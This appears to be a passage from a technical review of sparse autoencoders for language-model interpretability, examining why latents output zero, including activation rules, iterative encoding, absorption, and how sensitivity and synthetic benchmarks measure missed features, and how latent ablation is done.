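No one knows the true codes for dictionaries trained on language models, but we can still test whether better inference selects different latents. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) replaced the encoders of trained TopK dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). OMP picks the latent that best matches what remains of the activation, recalculates the strengths of all latents chosen so far, subtracts their combined contribution from the original activation, and repeats until it has k latents.

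For an ordinary dictionary with 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M and k = 64, OMP reduced the relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the activation) from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of this could come from better strengths for the same latents, as in the refinement experiments of Gao and colleagues. Mendoza-Smith's results for a more compact dictionary, in which each decoder direction has only 7 non-zero entries out of 512, help to separate the two effects:

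| Encoding, with 64 latents in each case | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 |
| 64 latents chosen at once, strengths recalculated | 0.546 |
| 64 latents chosen one at a time, strengths recalculated | 0.458 |

The last two methods both find the best strengths for the latents they choose, so the difference between them can only come from choosing different latents. That difference makes up almost four fifths of the total improvement. At least in this dictionary, the encoder assigns zero to many latents that a better search would have used.

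Even the first two methods set some different latents to zero. Both compute scores from the same directions, but the trained encoder also adds a learned bias to each latent's score. Their selections overlapped by roughly 82%. If that figure is the share of selected latents they have in common, about 12 of the 64 active latents on a typical token are selected only because of the bias.

Makhzani and Frey had argued that one pass should be enough. They describe TopK as the first round of an iterative method that estimates the active set, solves for the strengths and then corrects the active set. They reason that once training has brought the reconstruction error to zero, the first round must already be finding the right units. But SAEs for language models never reach zero error, and OMP's later steps do change the selection. The one-pass encoder remains in use because it is much faster. On the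 same graphics processor, OMP handled 207 tokens per second with the ordinary dictionary, while the trained encoder handled over two million.

A matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) selects latents one at a time during training as well. *SynthSAEBench* describes it as a TopK SAE that picks its k latents one after another instead of all at once and has no separate encoder. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. A latent can therefore also be zero because an earlier pick already accounted for its score. Suppose two latents' directions have an inner product of 0.9 and the activation lies exactly along the first, at strength 1. The latents score 1 and 0.9, so TopK with k = 2 could activate both. An MP-SAE picks the first, which leaves no remainder, so the second stays at zero.

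Matching pursuit can remove duplicates that TopK would keep. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result that it can find the right latents even in a dictionary with strong overlaps, as long as the overlaps occur only within small groups. But an early mistake can affect every later choice. If matching pursuit first picked the wrong one of two overlapping latents, little would be left for the right one to explain.

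Information from earlier tokens can also improve the encoding. Using trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) added a share of each latent's activation on an earlier token to the reconstruction of a later one. This reduced the error when the earlier activations came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled documents. For neighboring tokens, the best shares were mostly positive, which suggests that the encoder had left out part of what its own directions could explain. Some of the missing amount may belong to latents that were wrongly zero and some to active latents whose activations were too low, but the experiment does not separate the two.

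### Iterative codes also have a sparsity setting

Iterative methods also have the problem they expose. OMP stops at a chosen k, and FISTA has a penalty λ, so its zeros depend on an L1 boundary much like that of a ReLU dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues explain that minimizing an SAE's loss amounts to finding the most probable code under the assumption that codes are sparse. The penalty λ sets the strength of that assumption, and nothing in the language model determines its correct value.

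An iterative code may not contain exact zeros. O'Neill and colleagues trained a sparse coding method on GPT-2 small that ran 100 optimization steps on each batch, and none of its activations was exactly zero. They counted values below 0.00001 as zero, which left about 18.6 active latents on average, compared with 35.7 for their SAE. The lower number depends on the cutoff, so it does not show that the iterative code is better.

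An iterative code can show that a zero depends on the method, even though a lower reconstruction error does not make it the true code. Every code in Mendoza-Smith's comparison used exactly 64 latents, so a different sparsity target cannot explain why the selections differed. The synthetic experiments also give some reason to prefer the iterative codes, but only when the dictionary is correct.

The evidence is mixed for learned dictionaries. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews several comparisons. On Pythia-160M, optimizing the codes for each input made latents more selective for the tested concepts and generally improved interventions on the model. On Gemma 2 2B, MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but did worse when a classifier had to detect concepts from a few latents.

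If a latent stays at zero under every activation rule, every search method and a wide range of sparsity settings, that is good evidence that the dictionary does not need it to reconstruct the activation. It is weaker evidence that a feature is absent, because all the methods use the same dictionary directions. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the one-pass encoder and FISTA did about equally badly on the SAE's dictionary, so a zero could have been wrong even if both methods agreed on it.

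## What the score behind a zero shows

When the activation rule outputs zero for a latent, it discards the latent's score. Anyone who has the dictionary can recompute that score to see how far the latent was from being active.

### Three latents with the same output

On token A, TopK with k = 2 outputs zero for R, T and U, although their scores are quite different:

| Latent | Score on A | TopK output, k = 2 | Kind of score |
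|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 | 0 | positive, but outranked by P and Q |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | near zero |
| U | −0.5 | 0 | clearly negative |

The directions in this example are perpendicular and the biases are zero, so each score measures how far the activation extends along the corresponding direction. The activation extends 0.9 along R's direction, three quarters as far as it extends along the direction of Q, which TopK kept. It has almost no component along T's direction, and it extends 0.5 in the direction opposite to U's.

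Plain ReLU dictionaries produce only the last two cases, because they never set a positive score to zero. The cutoff for "near zero" is a convention, because the same score can be large in one dictionary and tiny in another.

### What a negative score can mean

It is tempting to treat a clearly negative score as stronger evidence of absence than a score near zero. But a score is a sum. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018), a theoretical analysis of when autoencoders recover known features, splits it into four parts:

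score = own feature's contribution + interference + noise + bias

Interference is again what the other features present contribute. Leaving out noise, at least four situations give U's score of −0.5:

| Situation | Own contribution | Interference | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation points the opposite way | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| The feature is present, but another one lowers the score | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
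| The feature is weakly present and the bias is low | 0.3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| The feature is absent and the bias is low | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the model may be representing something definite, such as the other end of a contrast. The second row is the earlier case of three directions at 120° to each other, where feature 1 was present at full strength but its latent scored −0.5. The feature is simply absent only in the last row.

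The 2018 analysis also gives a condition under which, with high probability, a ReLU activates the unit of every feature that is present. The weakest feature's contribution must exceed the sum of the worst likely interference, the noise and the size of a negative bias. The bound on interference grows with the strength of the strongest feature, so a negative score is least reliable for a weak feature on a token that also contains strong ones.

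Low biases are normal in sparse dictionaries. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) argues that an autoencoder needs a trained encoder bias for its units to be sparse, and gives a condition under which regularization keeps lowering a unit's average score during training. In a ReLU dictionary with 40 of 4,096 latents active, 99% of the scores on a token are zero or negative, most of them presumably for features unrelated to the text. So it makes more sense to compare a score with the latent's usual scores than with zero. If a latent typically scores −2 on unrelated text, a score of −0.5 is unusually high and may be evidence that its feature is present.

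### Latents that disappear when a noun gains an adjective

In August 2026, Bolik and colleagues looked at the scores behind many zeros in their comparison of nouns with and without adjectives. They built 200 sequences of prompts, each starting with a bare noun and adding as many as five adjectives for properties such as colour, size or condition. They called a latent lost if it was active on the bare noun but zero on the same noun with adjectives.

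Adding adjectives typically made 20% to 60% of the noun's latents disappear. The first adjective usually removed the most, and each later one removed fewer. Losses also grew with depth, reaching about 50% in the deeper layers after a single adjective. Some loss is unavoidable under TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, so each newly active one has to displace another. But losses were broadly similar in JumpReLU and ReLU dictionaries, which don't fix that number.

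In the middle of Gemma 3 270M, 60% of lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The corresponding shares were about 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Mistral 7B. These figures are somewhat uncertain because an SAE trained on one layer may produce false activations on another.

For the lost latents that had been active upstream, Bolik and colleagues divided the scores into two groups:

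- **Near zero** means between −θ and θ. For JumpReLU dictionaries, θ is the latent's own learned threshold. For all others it is 0.1.
- **Negative** means below −θ.

About 80% of these latents in Gemma 3 270M were near zero at the noun, and only a few were negative. Bolik and colleagues take this to mean the model removed the latents from the noun's activation rather than suppressing them with an opposing component.

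The scores do not quite establish this. A JumpReLU latent that is zero cannot score above θ, so it meets the upper limit of the "near zero" group automatically. The finding is therefore only that 80% of the latents scored above −θ, and the group combines scores like T's with positive scores that the threshold set to zero. A total near zero also does not mean that the feature's own contribution is near zero, since a contribution of 1.0 and interference of −0.9 add up to 0.1.

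### Why Mistral and GPT-2 look different

Almost all of Mistral's lost latents fell into the negative group. Bolik and colleagues suggest that Mistral removes them more strongly, but the activation rule could also explain much of the difference. The Mistral dictionary uses ReLU, so a lost latent's score cannot be positive, and "near zero" covers only −0.1 to 0. For Gemma's JumpReLU dictionaries, the range runs from −θ to θ and grows with the size of the model's activations. A score of −0.2 would count as negative for Mistral even if it were tiny for that dictionary.

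The choice of 0.1 is weakly justified. Bolik and colleagues call the value pragmatic and motivate it with a formula for how many directions fit into a space if every pair is at least a given angle apart. But small angles in that formula correspond to directions that nearly coincide, whereas a near-zero score requires nearly perpendicular directions.

In GPT-2 small, neither group accounted for a substantial share of the lost latents. Its dictionaries use TopK, so a latent can also score above 0.1 and still be lost because others outrank it, as happens to R on token A. Neither group includes this case, which probably explains many of GPT-2's lost latents, although some nouns consist of several tokens, and a latent could be near zero on one and negative on another.

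### Interference and absorption as explanations

One possible cause of the losses is interference. The adjective adds new directions to the activation, and some of them overlap negatively with the noun's latents. Bolik and colleagues tested this by taking the sum of up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions, scaling it to the length of a noun's activation, and adding it to that activation.

When all the added directions had positive weights, the loss rates in some layers were about as high as with real adjectives. The experimenters had only added to the activation, so these latents became zero without anyone deliberately removing what they detect. But in the Gemma models this happened mostly in early and middle layers, while real adjectives caused more loss in later ones. Negative and mixed weights had little effect on Gemma but a large effect on GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, even though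 real adjectives caused similar losses in all of them. Bolik and colleagues therefore think interference plausibly contributes to the losses but is not enough to explain them.

Their test is better evidence that interference can cause such losses than of how often it does. It uses a sum of random directions, equal in length to the activation, as a crude substitute for the word "yellow". The real word moves the activation in a particular way, which may overlap with the noun's latents more or less than the random sum does.

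The other possible cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent replaces a general one. If absorption were the main cause, Bolik and colleagues would expect the Gemma dictionaries to behave differently, because their Matryoshka training is meant to reduce it. The overall trends were similar across dictionary types, but this is weak evidence against absorption as the main cause. The dictionaries also belong to different language models and use different activation rules, and Matryoshka training does not eliminate absorption.

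Such losses do not always occur. Bolik and colleagues built synthetic activations by adding known, nearly perpendicular feature directions, then trained ReLU dictionaries on them. In sufficiently wide dictionaries, the latents active for two features together closely matched those active for each feature alone. Adjectives and nouns in a real model evidently combine less simply, or their directions overlap more.

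### Giving latents a sign

A dictionary can preserve some of the information in negative scores by allowing negative activations. AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) introduced the sign-aware gated SAE, which instead applies an upper and a lower threshold to each latent's gate score. The latent's activation is positive if the score is above the upper threshold, negative if it is below the lower one, and zero in the "dead zone" between them. As in an ordinary gated SAE, a separate path computes the strength, so the thresholds do not shrink it.

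The table applies both ideas to token A. The last column is a simplified version of the sign-aware rule that uses the score itself for both the gate and the strength:

| Latent | Score on A | TopK, k = 4 | AbsTopK, k = 4 | Thresholds at −0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
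| U | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both signed rules now distinguish U, whose direction the activation opposes, from T, along whose direction the activation has only a small component. They also reduce the squared error from 0.26 to 0.17, because U's component is larger than S's. With k = 2, however, AbsTopK would keep only P and Q, so R, T and U would all be zero again.

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on four language models. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. It also scored highest in 40 of 48 combinations of benchmark task, model and layer, and tied in one. In the task closest to reading features from a code, where a classifier has to detect a concept from a few latents, AbsTopK was best in six of eight cases. The absorption task comes closest to checking for wrong zeros, because it covers words whose first letter a probe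 can detect but the main latents for that letter miss. AbsTopK was also best in six of eight cases on this task, but never by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it came last in one case.

Wieciech and colleagues compared sign-aware dictionaries of 16,384 latents with gated dictionaries of 32,768 on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At 64 active latents, the sign-aware dictionaries explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the gated ones. Their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 points lower, so far fewer of their zeros came from latents that are always zero.

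### Negative rarely means opposite

Signed latents are meant to let a negative value represent an opposite, such as "woman" on a latent that is positive for "man". Wieciech and colleagues tested this on 150 latents that were active with both signs. Two language model judges read texts from each side of a latent and described how the two sides were related, without being told which method the latent came from.

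Only 2 of the 135 latents on which the judges agreed had clearly opposite sides. One of the few real contrasts was between concrete and abstract plural nouns. The judges considered the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for randomly paired sides (65%) and AbsTopK latents (59%). The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and both could make at least partial sense of both sides for just 36% of the latents. But they correctly identified all four clear opposites the researchers had included as a check, so they could recognise obvious cases.

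The training objective helps explain the result because it rewards a latent for reconstructing two features with one direction, whether or not their meanings are opposite. According to Wieciech and colleagues, two features can share a latent with no loss in reconstruction if their directions are exact opposites. If the directions are perpendicular, the latent fails to reconstruct half of what it should, but training may still favor sharing when the dictionary has too few latents.

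A negative activation therefore often means that some other feature is present, and it gives little information about the feature on the positive side. Sharing can also create a new kind of misleading zero, because the two features contribute to the score with opposite signs and can cancel out when they occur on the same token.

The two signs tend to have opposite effects on the language model. When the researchers pushed a sign-aware latent to strongly positive and then strongly negative values, the model's next-word probabilities changed in nearly opposite ways, with an average correlation of −0.83 between the two sets of changes. Random directions did not show this pattern. The sign thus seems to reflect a direction the model uses, even where nobody can name a contrast between the two signs.

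### What signed rules still set to zero

Signed latents are still zero most of the time. In the sign-aware dictionaries, the typical dead zone had a width of 6.7 to 11.7 standard deviations of the gate score, so a zero can mean that the score was moderately positive, moderately negative or anything in between.

Wieciech and colleagues emphasise that few scores lie close to a boundary. On average, only 0.02% to 0.06% of tokens had a score within 0.05 standard deviations of a boundary. But with 64 of 16,384 latents active, the average latent is active on just 0.4% of tokens. That makes roughly 6 to 16 borderline scores for every 100 activations, which is enough to matter to someone studying when a latent is active.

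Allowing negative values would also have preserved few of the latents that went to zero in Gemma when an adjective was added to a noun. About 80% of those that had been active upstream scored between −θ and θ at the noun, so a rule with thresholds at both values would still have set them to zero.

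## How often a zero is wrong when the feature is known to be present

The score behind a zero measures how far a latent was from being active, but not whether it should have been active. To find that out, an experimenter has to know from another source where the feature is present.

### Precision and recall

With that knowledge, an experimenter can treat the latent as a detector and count its errors. Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and its latent behaves like this:

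| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 70 | 10 |
| Latent zero | 30 | 9,890 |

The feature is present in 70 of the latent's 80 activations, so precision is 87.5%. The latent is active on 70 of the feature's 100 occurrences, so recall is 70%. The 30 wrong zeros lower recall but have no effect on precision. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.78 here. A low F1 score can come from wrong zeros, false activations or both.

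Of this latent's 9,920 zeros, 30 are wrong, or 0.3%. This low rate is weak evidence that the latent is reliable, because the feature is so rare that even a latent that was never active would be wrong on only 1% of its zeros. People tend to check a latent on texts where they have some reason to expect the feature. If the feature were present on half of those tokens, about 23% of the latent's zeros there would be wrong.

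Experimenters have determined whether a feature is present in three ways. They can build synthetic activations from features they chose, train a probe to find a feature in a real model's activations, or have a language model write texts that should activate the latent. Synthetic data and probes test whether the feature is in the activation, while generated texts test whether the concept is in the input, so a zero can be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

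### Synthetic features

*SynthSAEBench* generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws the features that are present. The most common has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, with weak correlations between them.
2. It arranges 10,884 of the 16,384 features in a hierarchy. A child feature, such as "poodle", can be present only if its parent, such as "dog", is present too, and each parent can have only one child present at a time.
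3. It draws a strength for each feature present, with averages between 4 and 5, and scales each child's strength with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant offset.

An activation contains 34 features on average. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because the researchers expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than a language model has features. A latent's best match is the feature whose direction is closest to its decoder direction.

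The paper plots precision and recall as curves for L0 values from 15 to 45. Recall rises with L0 and precision falls. The documentation of *SynthSAEBench* gives exact F1 scores at two matched values of L0:

| Dictionary | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 77.9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 79.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 79.2% |
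| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.578 | 0.556 | 76.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 83.5% |

These scores put an upper limit on the share of occurrences the latents missed. Precision cannot exceed 1, so a latent with an F1 score of F has a recall of at least F/(2 − F), and the same bound holds between average F1 and average recall. At L0 = 20, JumpReLU latents therefore missed at most 30% of their features' occurrences on average, Matryoshka latents at most 25%, and L1 latents at most 59%. The scores do not set a lower limit, because false activations alone could have produced any of them.

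The F1 scores of JumpReLU and BatchTopK fall by about nine points between L0 = 20 and L0 = 25. Recall generally rises with L0, so the drop must come from false activations, and the dictionaries at L0 = 25 probably have fewer wrong zeros despite their lower F1 scores.

The activation rule explains little of the difference among the top three rows. The Matryoshka dictionaries use the BatchTopK rule and differ from the plain BatchTopK ones mainly in their training loss, but score 0.15 higher at L0 = 25. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which select latents differently during training, score the same. Matching pursuit explains the most variance but has the lowest F1 scores. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstructions improved while its F1 score fell. They conclude that it exploits overlaps between directions without learning the features.

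The researchers also trained logistic-regression probes on the same activations, using the true labels of the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Each probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a fixed boundary, and the same kind of rule determines whether a JumpReLU latent is active or zero. An encoder with the probes' weights and boundaries would therefore miss only about 3% of these features' occurrences, far fewer than encoders trained without labels miss.

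Synthetic data is in some ways an easy case, because every feature is a single direction and most features vary little in strength. When the researchers made strengths vary more, F1 scores fell for every type of dictionary, as expected if weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from interference. *SynthSAEBench* scores may also have improved since. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes changes that Anthropic's model Claude found, but the researchers had not yet verified that the gains carry over to language models.

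### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that a wrong L0 changes what the latents detect as well as where the boundary between active and zero falls. A dictionary whose L0 is too low may therefore have the wrong latents, in addition to missing more occurrences of features.

Their main synthetic model has 50 features with perpendicular directions, and 11 are present on average. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary learned exactly the true directions. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent was a mixture.

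A dictionary built by hand had the true directions but an L0 of 5. On average 11 features are present and it can use only five, so it has to miss at least 55% of their occurrences. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary with mixed directions, so the reconstruction loss favors the wrong directions.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose features 0 and 1 have strength 1 whenever they are present, and feature 0 is present in 70% of the cases where feature 1 is. If only one latent can be active in those cases, representing feature 1 alone leaves an average squared error of 0.7. If the latent also contributes an amount c along feature 0's direction, the error becomes

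0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c²,

which is smallest at c = 0.7, where it is 0.21. The mixed latent is wrong about feature 0 in every case, but its average error is less than a third as large.

In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8 when two features were present on average. Even this small shortfall caused latents to mix in a positive part of a feature that tended to occur with their own, and a negative part of a feature that tended not to occur with it. The researchers suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative part of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

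Such a mixture can produce wrong zeros. For example, this latent's encoder row might be the French poetry direction minus 0.3 times the Harry Potter direction, scaled to length one, with the two directions perpendicular. French poetry at strength 1 then gives a score of 0.96. If Harry Potter is also present at strength 2, the score falls to 0.38, and a threshold of 0.5 sets the latent to zero. Lowering the threshold would restore this activation, but the latent's score would still depend on both features.

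Finding the right L0 is harder in a language model, where nobody knows how many features are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that if each latent represents a single feature, inactive latents should barely overlap with an arbitrary activation. They therefore ranked the projections of activations onto decoder directions and measured the size of those ranked too low to come from features that were present. In their toy model, this measure was smallest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen with this measure coincided with the best probing results. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

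The best number of active latents is not always the true number of features present. In *SynthSAEBench*, about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are present on average, yet JumpReLU and BatchTopK have higher F1 scores with 20 active latents than with 25. The documentation attributes this to absorption, which lets a dictionary represent a parent and child feature with a single active latent.

### Texts that should activate a latent

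For real language models, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated new texts to see how reliably latents respond. Their method has three steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the SAE and collect 15 short passages on which the latent is active. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a sample weighted by activation strength.
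2. Show these passages to GPT-4.1-mini and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share of texts on which it is active.

The prompt does not describe the latent, so an overly broad description cannot cause a failure. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many of the descriptions were too general.

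Tian and colleagues applied this to 29 JumpReLU dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the share of suitable texts on which a latent was zero roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Among dictionaries of the same width, those with higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

Some latents with a clear meaning still had low sensitivity. In one of the widest dictionaries, 1,347 latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Reading only the passages that activate these latents would not have revealed their low sensitivity.

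To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, the researchers had raters compare them with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent, raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. Bad generation therefore explains few of the failures, at least for the highly interpretable latents tested.

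The true miss rates are probably higher than these averages suggest. The generated texts mostly imitate examples with strong activations, which are the least likely to fall below a threshold. The researchers also excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples and those that often became zero when they shortened the passages. These exclusions removed 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Sensitivity rose with L0 here but fell as k grew in the paraphrase study by Huang and colleagues, which included latents barely above the cutoff. The emphasis on strong examples here may explain the difference.

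Tian and colleagues also compared seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Sensitivity fell with width for all of them, including Matryoshka dictionaries. ReLU dictionaries were the least sensitive on Gemma and among the least sensitive on Pythia, although a plain ReLU keeps every positive score. The other types were too close to rank reliably, and standard benchmarks may not be able to rank them either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used evaluation suite, and finds that even the most reliable one separates variants of the same architecture poorly.

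### When a more specific latent takes over

Absorption produces wrong zeros that sensitivity tests can easily miss, because the general latent fails only where a more specific latent is active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first produced absorption in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, an L1-penalized SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog".

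After this change, latent 0 was active when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, and zero when both occurred. Latent 1's decoder direction combined both features, so it could reconstruct both by itself. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and feature 1 on 5%, so latent 0 missed a fifth of its feature's occurrences. Its precision was perfect, and its activating examples would not have revealed the missed occurrences.

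The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption is sparser. With decoder directions of length one, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while the combined latent has an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Absorption also halves a penalty on the number of active latents, and under TopK it frees a place for another latent. All the rules can therefore favor absorption, even though they produce zeros differently.

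Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B using a property with an obvious correct answer, the first letter of a word. They gave the model prompts that ask for the first letter and trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on the activations at the word. For each probe, they chose the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to it. No SAE did as well as the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

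Latent 6510 at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was zero on "short", although the probe detected the letter and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responded specifically to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "S" probe as latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times latent 6510's usual activation, so it contributed about as much of the "S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

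A latent can have low recall without absorption. At layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". Each alone would miss many words that start with the letter, but a reader can identify both and combine them. With absorption, the missed words are scattered across latents for individual words, whose labels need not mention the letter. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

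### Information the model may not use

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. For example, a probe might recover the letter "S" from the activation on "short" even if that information doesn't affect anything the model does. The zero would then be wrong about what the probe detects, but not about any feature the model uses.

Chanin and colleagues tested this by ablation. They removed a latent's contribution from the activation and measured the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the incorrect ones. On "short", removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. They then removed the probe's "S" direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. The effect largely disappeared, so latent 1085 mattered mainly through its component along the "S" direction.

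This is strong evidence that the model used the information the probe had found, and that latent 6510's zero did not reflect it. But the prompt explicitly asks for the first letter. In an ordinary sentence about a short walk, the activation might contain the same information without it affecting the next word. So a probe is enough to show that the information is present, but showing that a zero is wrong about the model's behavior requires an ablation on the kind of text in question.

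### Four causes of the same zero

Recall counts all wrong zeros alike, but they can have at least four causes, which call for different tests:

| Cause | What happens to the score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | It is positive but too low | Lower the threshold and keep all weights fixed |
| Competition | It is positive, but k others are higher | Raise k or remove a higher-scoring latent |
| Absorption | The encoder lowers it when a specific latent is active | Find an active latent that contributes the feature's direction, and ablate that part |
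| Feature never learned | No latent has a score for this feature | Compare the feature's direction with all decoder directions, or train a wider dictionary |

The first two tests change only the rule, so they do not help with absorption in the toy model, where the general latent's encoder row has a negative component along the child's direction. If the row is the parent's direction minus the child's, the parent alone scores 1, and parent and child together score 0. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK would all output zero when both are present.

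*Broken Latents* reports an experiment that changes the encoder but keeps the activation rule. A tied SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, so it cannot learn to turn off the parent feature's latent when the child feature is present. In toy models with at least as many latents as features, tied ReLU SAEs recovered parent and child correctly. With too few latents they mixed features again, and tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something similar.

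Narrow dictionaries also have no latent for many features. Another toy model in *Broken Latents* had 20 features, and its SAE had only five latents. The SAE learned the five features with the highest product of frequency and squared strength, because omitting those would have added the most reconstruction error. The most common feature, present on 30% of inputs, was also the weakest and got no latent, so changing the threshold or k could not have produced an activation for it.

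*SynthSAEBench*'s recall measure leaves these features out, because it counts each latent only toward the feature it matches most closely. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. Even if the latents covered the 4,096 most common features, about 9 of the 34 features present on an average input would have no latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case on other synthetic data, where three of four SAE architectures recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

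The causes can also combine. Overlapping latents can raise a learned threshold, so absorption may leave a general latent with a positive score just below its threshold. Lowering the threshold would then make the latent active, and someone who stopped after this first test would blame the activation rule alone, even though absorption had helped set the threshold.

None of these studies measures how many of a dictionary's wrong zeros come from each of the four causes, so we can't tell what share a better activation rule would correct. The rule probably matters in some cases, since L1-penalized ReLU dictionaries did poorly both on synthetic data and in the sensitivity tests. But their directions were also worse in *SynthSAEBench*. At L0 = 25, their average similarity to the true directions was 0.60, compared with 0.75 for JumpReLU, so the activation rule alone may not explain their poor results.

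## Setting a latent to zero as an intervention

The zeros discussed so far come from the activation rule, but researchers also set active latents to zero themselves to find out what a language model does without them. Chanin and colleagues did this on the word "short" to show that the model was using the information about the letter "S". Setting a latent to zero can leave a model in quite different states, depending on the SAE's activation rule and on how the experimenter handles the reconstruction error.

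### Subtracting one latent

Ablating latent j on a token takes five steps:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record the activation x.
2. Encode x, decode the result to get the reconstruction x̂, and store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Set the latent's activation zⱼ to zero and decode again, which gives x̂ − zⱼdⱼ.
4. Add e back.
5. Run the remaining layers on the result and compare the output with that of the unedited model.

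Steps 3 and 4 together give

x′ = x̂ − zⱼdⱼ + e = x − zⱼdⱼ.

The edit therefore only subtracts the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the model's own activation. Chanin and colleagues keep the error so that inserting the SAE does not by itself change the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) do the same, and they apply the edit at every prompt position except the first.

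An experimenter who skips step 4 both removes the latent and replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction. For token A in the six-latent example under TopK with k = 2, the reconstruction contains only P and Q, so it lacks the components along R, S, T and U, which have a combined squared length of 1.23. Removing Q takes away another 1.44. Almost half of the edit, by squared length, therefore has nothing to do with Q, and that part could also change the output. It helps to use the model's output on the reconstruction with Q included as the baseline, but later layers are nonlinear, so removing Q may have a different effect when R is missing too.

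### What the subtraction leaves behind

The table shows how far the activation on token A extends along each direction after an experimenter sets P to zero. As before, the L1 penalty has λ = 1 and the JumpReLU threshold is 0.5.

| State of the activation | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| P ablated under JumpReLU or TopK | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
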